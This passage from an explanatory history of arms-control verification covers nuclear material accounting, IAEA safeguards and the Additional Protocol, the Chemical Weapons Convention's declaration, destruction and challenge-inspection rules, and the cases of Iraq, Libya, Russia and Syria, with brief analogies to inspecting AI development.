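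Fetter considered 67 artificial radioactive isotopes with half-lives over a century as possible traces. He rejected those that escape as gas, could be contamination from the fuel, or are not made by slow neutrons from natural elements, which left ten. Calcium and nickel work better than carbon-14, which would give unreliable readings in a graphite core because nitrogen also produces it and the nitrogen content changes over the reactor's life. Eight parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as the carbon does.

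Laboratories can measure these traces to within a few percent, but gaps in what inspectors know about the reactor's design and operation raise the error in the final estimate to about 10%. For a small reactor that has made 30 kg of plutonium, that is 3 kg, less than a significant quantity. The United States made 103 tonnes in its government reactors, and 10% of that is more than 10 tonnes, or about 1,300 significant quantities. The method can therefore check a small programme like North Korea's much more closely than a large nuclear power's. It also measures neutrons rather than plutonium, so a state could claim it used some of them to make tritium, another weapons ingredient.

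Fetter proposed a similar test for enrichment plants. Natural uranium contains traces of a third form, uranium-234, and making weapons-grade uranium leaves slightly less of it in the tails than making power-station fuel does. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 differs by 10 to 12%, which a laboratory can easily detect. But the uranium-234 in ore can vary by more than 10% from one mine to another, so inspectors need to know where the uranium came from. They also need to see all the tails. Fetter estimated that concealing a tenth of American production of highly enriched uranium would require hiding 100,000 tonnes of depleted uranium.

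Göttsche and Glaser, in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, consider this kind of reconstruction essential if the nuclear-weapon states ever disarm, because those states built up their stocks without international monitoring. They add that the methods still need development and demonstration.

### America's missing plutonium

In 1996 the United States published its plutonium accounts for the previous fifty years. The government had every reason to know where its plutonium was, and it had guarded the stuff closely since 1944. The books still did not balance. In tonnes, the account to September 1994 was

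111.4 received − 9.2 removed + 0.1 for secret transactions and rounding − 99.5 in stock = 2.8.

Officials call the last figure an inventory difference, the newer American term for material unaccounted for (MUF). It was about 2.5% of all the plutonium the country had made or acquired, or 350 significant quantities.

The US Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 accounts, attributes the difference mainly to poor measurement, including measurement of waste and plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment. About 68% of the difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were cruder. The plants that handled the most plutonium also had the biggest differences, which fits accumulated measurement error better than theft. The department did not rule out theft on those grounds, and said it and its contractors had investigated every difference.

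Later work supported this explanation but did not close the gap. By 2009 the difference had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, because workers cleaning out two old plants, Rocky Flats and Hanford, had recovered 0.4 tonnes. In *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944 - 2009* (2012), the Department of Energy concluded that a large part of the remainder was probably in waste, because staff had understated the waste's plutonium content when they discarded it. The department traced 0.8 tonnes to shipments from Rocky Flats to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s.

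If inspectors had found the same 2.8 tonnes missing in a country they distrusted, they could not have told from the number alone whether the material was in old pipes or a secret store. Treating every gap as a violation would condemn honest states with long production histories, but excusing gaps of 2.5% would let a large producer keep an arsenal.

### Iraq's unexplained weapons (to 2003)

The gaps in Iraq's declarations concerned chemical and biological weapons more than nuclear ones. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few usable records. After it admitted this, UN inspectors tried to work out how much it had made, used and destroyed, but the figures never matched.

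The nuclear account was much more complete. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA said that by then it had accounted for all the nuclear material of significance to Iraq's weapons programme and had removed or disabled the means of making more. The agency could do little to update that finding over the next four years. Its yearly visits, such as the one in January 2002, covered only uranium already under seal at Tuwaitha, according to the IAEA (2002).

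Inspections resumed in November 2002. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who now led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, gave the Security Council an example of the gaps in Iraq's declarations. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000 dropped. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned in February against assuming that these weapons existed, but said it was possible that they did.

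The US government concluded that Iraq still had undeclared weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. He cited intelligence reports and quantities that Iraq had not accounted for. The invasion began in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to find the weapons, reported in September 2004 that it had found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year.

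Iraq had lied repeatedly in 1991, so it was reasonable to doubt its second denial. But the discrepancy between two sets of wartime bomb figures showed only that at least one set was wrong. The accounts would have the same shortfall whether Iraq had hidden the weapons or destroyed them without witnesses. Iraq could resolve the shortfall only with records that it no longer had or had never kept.

Kelley says that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that a large, experienced IAEA team thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear programme. This did not prevent the war, and Kelley concludes that other governments may not accept that a country has disarmed even when inspectors do.

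### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA had begun to change its methods long before 2003. In 1992 its Board affirmed that safeguards covered material a state should have declared as well as the material it did declare. This settled whether the agency was responsible for undeclared material, but not how much access it should have. In 1997 the Board approved the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, usually called the Additional Protocol. States can choose whether to add it to their existing safeguards agreements, but a state that does must accept all of its measures.

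Several provisions closely match what inspectors had missed in Iraq. A state must describe its uranium mines and ore plants, which the older accounts left out. It must report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. At a place like Tuwaitha, that includes buildings in the three-quarters of the site that inspectors previously did not see.

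Inspectors may go anywhere on such a site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can visit the other declared places to resolve a question or an inconsistency. Elsewhere in the country they may ask to take environmental samples at a particular location, and a state that cannot admit them must try to satisfy the request by other means. Inspectors are still far from free to go where they like, but Baker judges that it is politically much easier to visit a suspect site this way than through a special inspection.

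An inspector can take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth. A laboratory can then analyse individual particles of uranium from the cloth. If a particle is enriched to 90% and the plant's operator claims to stop at 4%, the operator has to explain the difference. The explanation may be innocent, because second-hand equipment can carry dust from another country. Clean samples are weaker evidence than contaminated ones, because inspectors can only sample places they have thought to visit.

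The IAEA combines these results with satellite images and information from other governments to make the judgement of the country as a whole that Hooper described. If the evidence is consistent and shows no sign of undeclared material or activities, the agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For other states with ordinary agreements, it normally draws this conclusion only about declared material.

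The broader conclusion is a judgement about probability, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret plant, and that their methods would reveal such a plant 80% of the time. They search and find nothing. The chance that the plant exists is now

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

If a hidden stock had a 10% chance of existing and the search methods worked 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 0.6%. More kinds of evidence would lower it further if no single trick could defeat them all, but no search that might miss something can bring it to zero. In practice nobody knows the starting chance or the detection rate, so experts have to argue about how thorough the search was.

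The record since 1997 is encouraging but limited. Baker found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied, but also few known attempts to cheat, and undiscovered programmes would not be counted. Libya, which had no protocol in force, disclosed a secret enrichment effort in late 2003. According to Kelley, Western intelligence agencies had closely followed Libya's dealings with a Pakistani smuggling network but were surprised to learn that Libya had also received drawings for a bomb.

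For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, the same number as for 2024 and about two in five of those under safeguards. It was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The agency reconsiders each state every year. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reported in November that the United Arab Emirates had received the conclusion for the fourth year running, which allows the agency to streamline its routine checks there. The agency again did not draw the conclusion for Ukraine. It saw no sign of a weapons programme, but the war prevented its inspectors from reaching some of the material that Ukraine had declared.

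## Chemical weapons are declared, destroyed on a timetable and open to inspection on demand (1993 to 2023)

Diplomats finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, the date from which its main destruction deadlines run. Under the treaty itself, any member may request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, gained a practical way to reach undeclared places only in 1997, under a protocol that governments may decline.

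### The first thirty days

A government must send the OPCW its declaration within 30 days of joining. Article III requires it to say whether it owns chemical weapons and whether any, including another state's, are in places it controls. If so, it must give their exact locations, the total quantity and a detailed inventory, and include a general plan for destroying them.

The declaration also covers the past. A member must list every plant that has made chemical weapons on its territory since 1 January 1946. According to the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, the entry for each plant includes its owners and operators since 1946 and its location down to the building number. The member must also declare laboratories and test sites used mainly to develop such weapons, and any transfers of weapons to or from another country that totalled more than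 a tonne of one chemical in a year. If records from before 1970 are incomplete, the government may send what it still has and explain the gaps.

Inspectors can compare this history with the present stock. If one country reports that it shipped 40 tonnes of mustard agent to another in 1975, the recipient has to show where the agent went.

States declare old and abandoned weapons on separate lists. Old weapons are those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too decayed to use. Abandoned weapons are those one state left on another's territory without its consent, such as the shells Japanese forces left in China in 1945.

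The rules exempt some items from declaration, much as nuclear accounts leave out uranium ore. A government may choose not to declare chemical weapons that have been buried on its territory since before 1977 or were dumped at sea before 1985. For tear gas and other riot control agents, it has to name the chemicals but need not give the amounts.

### Checking the list against the bunkers

The inventory is detailed enough for an inspector to check a storage site against it. The convention's Verification Annex, under *A. Declarations* on the OPCW's website, requires the site's coordinates and a diagram that shows each bunker. For each chemical, the government lists the type and calibre of the munitions, their number and the nominal weight of chemical in each. If it declares 4,000 shells in a bunker, each holding 2.5 kg, an inspector who counts only 3,900 knows that 250 kg of the declared 10 tonnes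 is missing.

The government must give inspectors access as soon as it has submitted the declaration. From then on, it may move weapons off the site only to a destruction plant. It may maintain the weapons but not replace the chemical or the casings, since that would make the inventory useless.

Inspectors may count everything at the site, everything in the buildings they pick, or every weapon of a particular type. They apply seals during the count so that nobody can remove a shell unnoticed. They can open any bunker and choose shells and containers for sampling. An inspector marks each chosen item with a tamper-evident tag, and sampling may wait until the item reaches the destruction plant, which avoids opening a corroded nerve agent shell in a storage bunker. After the first count, inspectors return with 48 hours' notice, on dates the host cannot predict, until the site is empty.

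Trapp (2019) says in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that chemistry mostly does not suit the strict accounting that nuclear inspectors use, and that chemical inspectors have to rely on risk assessment and spot checks. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later spent 13 years at the OPCW, treats declared weapons as the exception because they are discrete objects that people can count, seal and follow.

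Under the annex, these inspections are meant to confirm "the accuracy of the relevant declarations", so they check whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete.

### What the chemical industry declares

Many chemicals used in weapons also have peaceful uses, so Article VI of the convention requires a second set of declarations for civilian plants. The convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Companies may produce thousands of tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The thresholds in the table come from *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) and *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*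 (Bertha, 2021).

| Chemicals | Amount that brings a site into the declaration |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 grams made in a year |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne made, processed or consumed in a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes made in a year |
| Other organic chemicals | More than 200 tonnes made in a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

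Governments update these declarations every year. They report the past year's activity within 90 days of its end and, for the scheduled chemicals, also forecast their plants' activity for the coming year. A government that plans to open a new Schedule 1 plant must tell the OPCW 180 days before the plant starts operating. OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites. DESNZ, the UK energy department that handles this work, says that most but not all declared sites are eligible for inspection.

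The OPCW can find some omissions by comparing trade reports. Exporting and importing countries both report their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, country by country. If one government reports sending another 60 tonnes of a chemical and the other reports receiving 20, they have to explain the difference. Tanzman and Kellman warn that this works only if most governments report accurately and on time, because otherwise a real violation could be "lost in the noise" of ordinary paperwork failures.

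According to Trapp, almost a third of initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. The United States sent its industry declaration late because it had not yet passed the necessary law. The OPCW generally treated such lapses as administrative problems and offered help, which slowly improved the paperwork. In 2013, 97 members still had not adopted all the measures needed to carry out the convention.

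The ban covers any chemical intended for use in weapons, but routine industry inspections are based on the treaty's lists of chemicals (its schedules). Bertha points out that a dangerous chemical missing from these lists can escape routine checks.

### A timetable for destruction

Members had ten years from 29 April 1997 to destroy their most dangerous weapons, known as Category 1, which use Schedule 1 chemicals. The annex divides that time into phases.

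| Deadline | Share of Category 1 weapons destroyed | Tonnes from a stock of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 (April 2000) | 1% | 400 |
| Year 5 (April 2002) | 20% | 8,000 |
| Year 7 (April 2004) | 45% | 18,000 |
| Year 10 (April 2007) | 100% | 40,000 |

More than half of the destruction was due in the last three years. A government first had to design a plant, build it and learn to run it safely, and meeting the 1% target mainly showed that the plant worked. Under the annex, the order of destruction takes account of this "gradual acquisition of experience".

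Security was another reason for the phases. A government that destroyed its whole stock in the first year would have to trust its rivals to follow. With phases, each side can check that the others have destroyed 20% of their stocks before it goes on to 45%. Percentage targets also preserve the ratio between unequal stocks. If one state starts with 40,000 tonnes and its rival with 1,000, after seven years they may have at most 22,000 and 550 tonnes left. At those limits, the larger stock is still forty times the smaller, but the gap has shrunk from 39,000 tonnes to 21,450.

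States had to destroy weapons based on other chemicals (Category 2) and unfilled munitions and equipment (Category 3) within five years, in equal yearly amounts. The annex measures chemicals by weight, empty munitions by the volume they could hold, and equipment by the number of items.

The annex also has a rule for binary weapons, munitions that hold two less dangerous chemicals that form a nerve agent when they mix. It counts such a weapon by the amount of agent that its key component could produce, and requires the owner to destroy a matching amount of the other component. Without this rule, a state could have met its destruction percentages by destroying tonnes of an ordinary alcohol while keeping the ingredient that is hard to make.

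### Witnessing destruction

Each government chooses how to destroy its weapons, but it may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Destruction has to turn the chemical "in an essentially irreversible way" into something unsuitable for weapons. This standard is much harder to apply to deleting a computer file. According to the OPCW's text of Article IV, the government pays for destroying its weapons and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who watch.

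The OPCW sends a team to a new destruction plant at least 240 days before work begins, to learn the process and test its monitoring plan. Inspectors return at least 60 days before the start to install their own instruments. Once destruction begins, the host tells the inspectors at least four hours before each shipment leaves storage, with the type and number of weapons on board. The inspectors check the shipment on arrival. They may stay at the plant for as long as it operates. They watch the weapons go in, follow the analysis of samples, and check the waste chemicals and the crushed or cut metal casings that come out.

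When destruction is complete, the OPCW compares the original declaration with the later amendments, the inspectors' counts and the destruction records. Every declared chemical weapon has to pass through a destruction plant, so OPCW inspectors eventually see the whole declared stock instead of relying on a sample as nuclear inspectors do.

### Missed deadlines and the last rocket

The timetable proved too optimistic. Russia had no destruction plant in operation by April 2000 and reached the 1% target only in 2003. The annex allows a member to ask for more time, up to 15 years after the convention took effect. Five of the eight declared possessors asked for and received extensions; Albania, Iraq and Syria did not. South Korea's new deadline was the end of 2008. Russia and the United States, which together had more than nine-tenths of the declared tonnage, received the maximum extension, to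 29 April 2012.

Both missed that deadline too. According to Trapp, the members had prepared for this during more than a year of negotiation. They could have amended the treaty to allow more time, but that would have made the breach look normal. They could also have started the treaty's sanctions procedure, but that might have lost them the cooperation of the two countries that still had weapons to destroy. In December 2011 they instead decided that destruction must continue under inspection, with new completion dates, regular reports and visits by members of the Executive Council. The decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both times in its preamble. The Indian defence research institute IDSA (2017) described the yearly visits as a way to underline the political importance of the missed deadline, and expected the United States to need until 2025 or 2030 to finish.

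Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared rocket in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline and eleven after the final one. The delay arose mainly because protecting workers and neighbours from the chemicals was much harder and more expensive than expected. In the OPCW's final figures, which India's NACWC reproduces, Category 1 weapons made up 70,493 of the 72,304 declared tonnes. Fourteen members had declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors made 2,053 visits to check destruction.

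The delay damaged confidence less than it might have. The weapons awaiting destruction were listed and kept in sealed or guarded bunkers, and inspectors could check that they were there. Other members knew that Russia and the United States were late, but they did not have to wonder whether the remaining weapons had disappeared.

### Challenge inspections, hour by hour

Routine inspectors go to declared sites, so the convention needed another way to look for weapons that a member had not declared. *Article IX*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The requesting member must say which rule it thinks the other has broken, give the information behind its suspicion, and send the request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time.

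The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both governments have seats on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to stop it. The Council's ordinary decisions need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes. If inspections needed the Council's approval under that rule, 14 members could prevent one by abstaining.

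A challenge inspection does not need the host's agreement, unlike the special inspection that North Korea refused in 1993. A CWC member that refuses to let the inspectors in breaks the treaty.

Preparations for a challenge inspection begin while the Council considers the request. Most deadlines run from the inspection team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry, according to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

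| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Up to 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Up to 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary in the request or proposes another |
| Up to 36 hours | The host takes the team to the boundary, where inspectors begin to watch the exits |
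| Up to 108 hours | Any remaining talks about the boundary end, and the team enters |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The host cannot use the boundary talks to exclude a suspicious building from the inspection, because any boundary it proposes must enclose the whole area in the request. If the two sides fail to agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the location, the host's proposed boundary applies. During the talks, inspectors may take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site. Access is much faster at sites the host has already declared, in many cases after a briefing of no more than three hours.

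A host can take up to five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. A full day could pass before anyone has to record the traffic, counting the 12 hours' notice and the first 12 hours after the team lands. In 1991, Iraq emptied a military camp of its enrichment equipment in three days. A host would have time to move drums of nerve agent, but removing every trace from floors, drains and soil takes longer, and sampling is meant to detect what remains.

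Inspectors may look inside vehicles that leave the site, subject to the host's right to protect secrets. They may not search people or private cars. This exemption matters little when inspectors are looking for artillery shells, but it would matter a great deal if they were looking for a portable drive containing a model's weights.

### What the host may cover up

Once inside, the team works under managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them and, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into a particular area. It may also limit the chemical analysis to whether chemicals on the three schedules or their breakdown products are present.

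In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to chemical weapons. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may take its constitution's rules on property and searches into account, but may not use them to hide a violation. The inspection team's report describes how much access it received, so other members can draw their own conclusions if the host withheld any.

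Managed access is a sensible way to reconcile inspection with legitimate secrecy. A company that makes medicines does not want rivals to learn its process, and an air force does not want foreigners near its radar. But each protective measure also gives a violator a way to hide evidence, as the limit on chemical analysis shows. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, were not on any schedule before 2020. If a host had insisted on the limit, a laboratory could have reported that none of the listed chemicals was present, even in samples from a room where Novichok was stored.

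The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The Council then decides whether there has been a violation and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

### Why nobody has asked for one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2021, according to Bertha, and no later request had become public as of December 2026. OPCW inspectors have rehearsed the procedure many times with volunteer governments.

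Money does not explain the lack of requests. A government that requests an inspection pays for its own observer and might have to contribute to the cost of the inspection if the Council finds that it abused its right, but otherwise the expense is small. The OPCW's own finances may become a problem, but governments were not making requests when it had enough money either. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the new Director-General told members in November 2026 that the agency was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its dues.

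The political risk matters more. A request is a public accusation, and if inspectors find nothing after five days' delay, the accused government can present their report as proof of innocence. Trapp says that members seem to have feared excessive political risks in Syria's case, and that a badly handled investigation could have damaged the procedure itself. Bertha adds that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more people will expect from it. This gives every government a reason to wait for another to make the first request.

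Fear of retaliation probably adds to this reluctance, since an accused government could demand an inspection of its accuser's military laboratories, but the evidence is thin. In the convention's early years, the United States accused at least one other member of violations without requesting an inspection, which is consistent with this explanation. But Cuba, which had far fewer secret sites to protect, also didn't request an inspection when it accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay. Most of the convention's 193 members have no military chemistry they need to hide, and they have been just as reluctant to request inspections.

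Governments may avoid requesting challenge inspections because powerful allies protect the suspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these inspections "historically go uninvoked when a violator has a great-power patron". They therefore propose letting unusual computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Under the voting rule, an ally can do little to stop a chemical inspection, but it can make the result useless. Russia repeatedly vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had blamed its ally Syria for chemical attacks, and the OPCW's Council could not agree on a response. A government that expects this has little reason to risk an accusation. This explanation fits Syria well, but it is weaker for the convention's first fifteen years, when, according to Trapp, the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus.

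Under the convention, governments should first try gentler options whenever possible. A member can ask another for an explanation, and the other must answer within ten days. It can also ask the Council to obtain an explanation or have experts examine the evidence, and after 60 days without a solution it can call for a special meeting of all members. Trapp judges that private consultations of this kind worked reasonably well, if sometimes slowly, before the war in Syria. A challenge inspection would have been far out of proportion to an unclear declaration or a missing form.

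Syria is a useful test of these explanations, because in 2013 the Council gave members an even stronger right there. It told inspectors to visit any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, and kept no power to vote against a visit. No member used this right, and the Director-General set up missions with the Syrian government's consent instead. If difficult procedures had been the main obstacle, making them easier should have produced some requests. Members seem to have been deterred by having to make an accusation and by doubt that anything would follow from it. Trapp also describes a drawback of relying on consent. The missions had no rules that all members had agreed in advance, so Syria and Russia could attack their methods whenever they disliked the findings.

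The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that. The threat is presumably weaker now than it was in 1997, because no government has requested one in almost thirty years.

### Weapons outside the declared total

The destruction completed in 2023 covered only declared stockpiles in member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the convention, so they had declared nothing under it. IDSA expects old shells to keep turning up in fields and building sites for years, if not decades. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Syria went on using chemical weapons after inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stock.

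Libya's false declaration was discovered by accident. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the convention in early 2004, soon after giving up its nuclear programme, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in containers and more than 3,000 empty bombs. OPCW inspectors checked these and watched Libya destroy the bombs and later start destroying the mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government told the OPCW that it had found more mustard agent, including several hundred artillery shells filled with it. Inspectors went to Libya in January 2012 and confirmed the find.

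For more than seven years the inspectors had been checking an incomplete list, which included bulk chemical and empty bombs but omitted the weapons that an army could have fired at once. Routine inspections did not reveal the omission, and no other member had asked to look elsewhere. It came to light because the people who had hidden the shells lost power, as had happened with Romania's secret nuclear work. Article IV requires members to report, secure and destroy any weapons they discover after their first declaration, so the new government could correct the list without its disclosure being treated as an admission of guilt.

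Russia's case is still in dispute. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons, somebody used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say who made it. The British government blamed the Russian state.

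Russia denies any part in the attack. It says it has destroyed all its chemical weapons, that neither it nor the Soviet Union had a programme called Novichok, and that other countries' laboratories could have made the agent. Several countries studied these chemicals after Soviet scientists described them publicly in the 1990s, so the identity of the poison alone does not prove where it came from. Britain's case also rests on the movements of two men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

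If Britain is right, Russia either left something off its declaration or made the poison later. A record of destroying 40,000 tonnes does not rule out either. Small gaps in the chemical accounts, like those in the nuclear ones, are tolerable because an army needs large quantities, but an assassin needs only a few milligrams, far below the 100 grams at which a laboratory making a Schedule 1 chemical must be declared.

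Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1 at the time. Bertha says they were therefore not subject to declaration, which is true only under the industry rules. A government that held them as weapons still had to declare them, because the Verification Annex sets out how members should list a weapon whose chemical is on no schedule. After Salisbury, members added three new families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the schedules since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), and it took effect in June 2020.

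That August the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and was later taken to hospital in Berlin. German, French and Swedish laboratories identified a Novichok agent, and the OPCW's tests confirmed this. The agent resembled the chemicals that members had just added to Schedule 1 but was not itself listed. Russia again denied responsibility and said that its doctors had found no poison.

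Trapp notes that Britain suspected Russia of having an undeclared programme but had never formally pursued the suspicion at the OPCW. In October 2021, Britain joined 44 other members in sending Russia questions about Navalny under the ten-day clarification rule. Russia replied with questions of its own, and no member asked for a challenge inspection.

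## Syria's hidden chemical weapons and Iran's unlocated uranium (2013 to 2026)

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false when the government submitted it in 2013, and inspectors needed more than twelve years to find weapons it had left out. The IAEA regularly checked Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since.

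### The list Syria submitted

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed rebels. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria then agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to join the CWC and give up its stockpile (RTHK, 2026).

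The convention's ordinary timetable did not apply, because Syria joined more than ten years after the treaty took effect. In such cases the OPCW's Executive Council sets the terms, and it gave Syria until mid-2014. Building a destruction plant during a civil war was impractical, so ships took most of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals abroad for other members to destroy. Syria also declared 27 production facilities. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 and of all the chemicals shipped abroad, according to its monthly report for May 2026, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026).

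Syria has therefore destroyed almost everything it declared, but in the same report the OPCW repeats that it still cannot consider the declaration accurate and complete.

### How inspectors came to doubt it

The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in April 2014, about six months after Syria submitted its list, because the first checks had found many inconsistencies. The team had to reconstruct more than four decades of work at dozens of places. The OPCW reports in *Declaration Assessment Team* that the team took more than 160 samples, held more than 70 interviews and obtained more than 100 documents from Syria.

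Samples gave the team its best evidence. Nerve agents break down into other chemicals that can remain in soil and equipment for years, so a laboratory can still show, long after an agent has gone, that somebody handled it at a site. Syria first declared four chemical agents and later added a fifth. According to Al-Bab (2020), almost three years into the process, inspectors had detected four more in samples, and Syria had not adequately explained any of them.

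At one production facility, the team collected samples over seven years with Syrian officials present, and the samples consistently showed signs of nerve agents. Syrian experts offered explanations, but the team interviewed 13 people connected with the site, and their accounts conflicted with the government's. In March 2021 the OPCW's head told members that the explanations could not account for the samples and that Syria had to declare the agents it had made or loaded into weapons there (*Statement by the Director-General Following Discussions Under Agenda Item 6(C)*, OPCW, 2021). Syria replied that discussions were still going on.

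By then Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. It had admitted to another production facility, four more research sites, five more agents and several thousand large munitions. According to the Director-General, the amendments were "always in line with" the team's findings. Al-Bab acknowledges that poor record-keeping could explain some of the omissions. But several thousand munitions are hard to overlook, and a government that was honestly correcting its records would probably have found some of the omissions before the inspectors did.

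The Assad government made 20 amendments before it fell, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025), but they did little to close the case. In January 2022, 20 of the 24 issues that inspectors had raised were still open, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). By May 2026, inspectors had resolved three more issues and added two, leaving 19 of 26 open.

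### Why proof took so much longer than suspicion

Syria's own amendments had proved that its first declaration was incomplete, but not that it still had weapons. The 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun strongly suggested that it did. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

The samples could not settle this either, because traces in a drain show that an agent was once there but reveal little about how much there was or what happened to the rest. Syria said it had used up or destroyed the missing stock before it joined the convention. The OPCW could not verify this for several hundred tonnes of agent, thousands of munitions, or both. After Iraq, inspectors had good reason not to treat such a gap as proof of a hidden stockpile.

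To prove that Syria had kept weapons, inspectors had to find some, so they needed to know where to look and be allowed in. The Assad government controlled access to the sites, the archives and the people who had run the programme. The assessment team worked through consultations with that government. According to the United Nations, more than two and a half years passed between the 24th round and the 25th, a gap that ended in the autumn of 2023.

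In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve every open issue. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the convention's other members suspended some of its rights. The suspension embarrassed the government but did not get inspectors into any more buildings. Members also had the right to demand an inspection of a specific Syrian site, but they would have had to know which site to name.

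At the Security Council in September 2026, Russia's delegate accused OPCW staff of politicising the issue and artificially prolonging it for more than ten years (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, transcript, 2026). The inspectors were right that Syria's declaration omitted weapons. Still, a suspected state does need some protection against an endless investigation, because inspectors can always ask another question.

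### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons work. Its teams began visiting in March 2025. By late January 2026 they had been to four declared locations and 15 suspected ones, according to the OPCW's January 2026 monthly report. At that pace, visiting 100 suspected locations would take about five and a half years.

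The inspectors now had evidence that the old government had withheld from them. In October 2025 the UK government said nerve agent traces had been found at a site Syria had never declared. Samples from decaying, buried barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and further samples from them contained a second. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March another three boxes with more than 7,500 pages. The OPCW asked to interview 23 people linked to the old programme, and the authorities said 11 were available.

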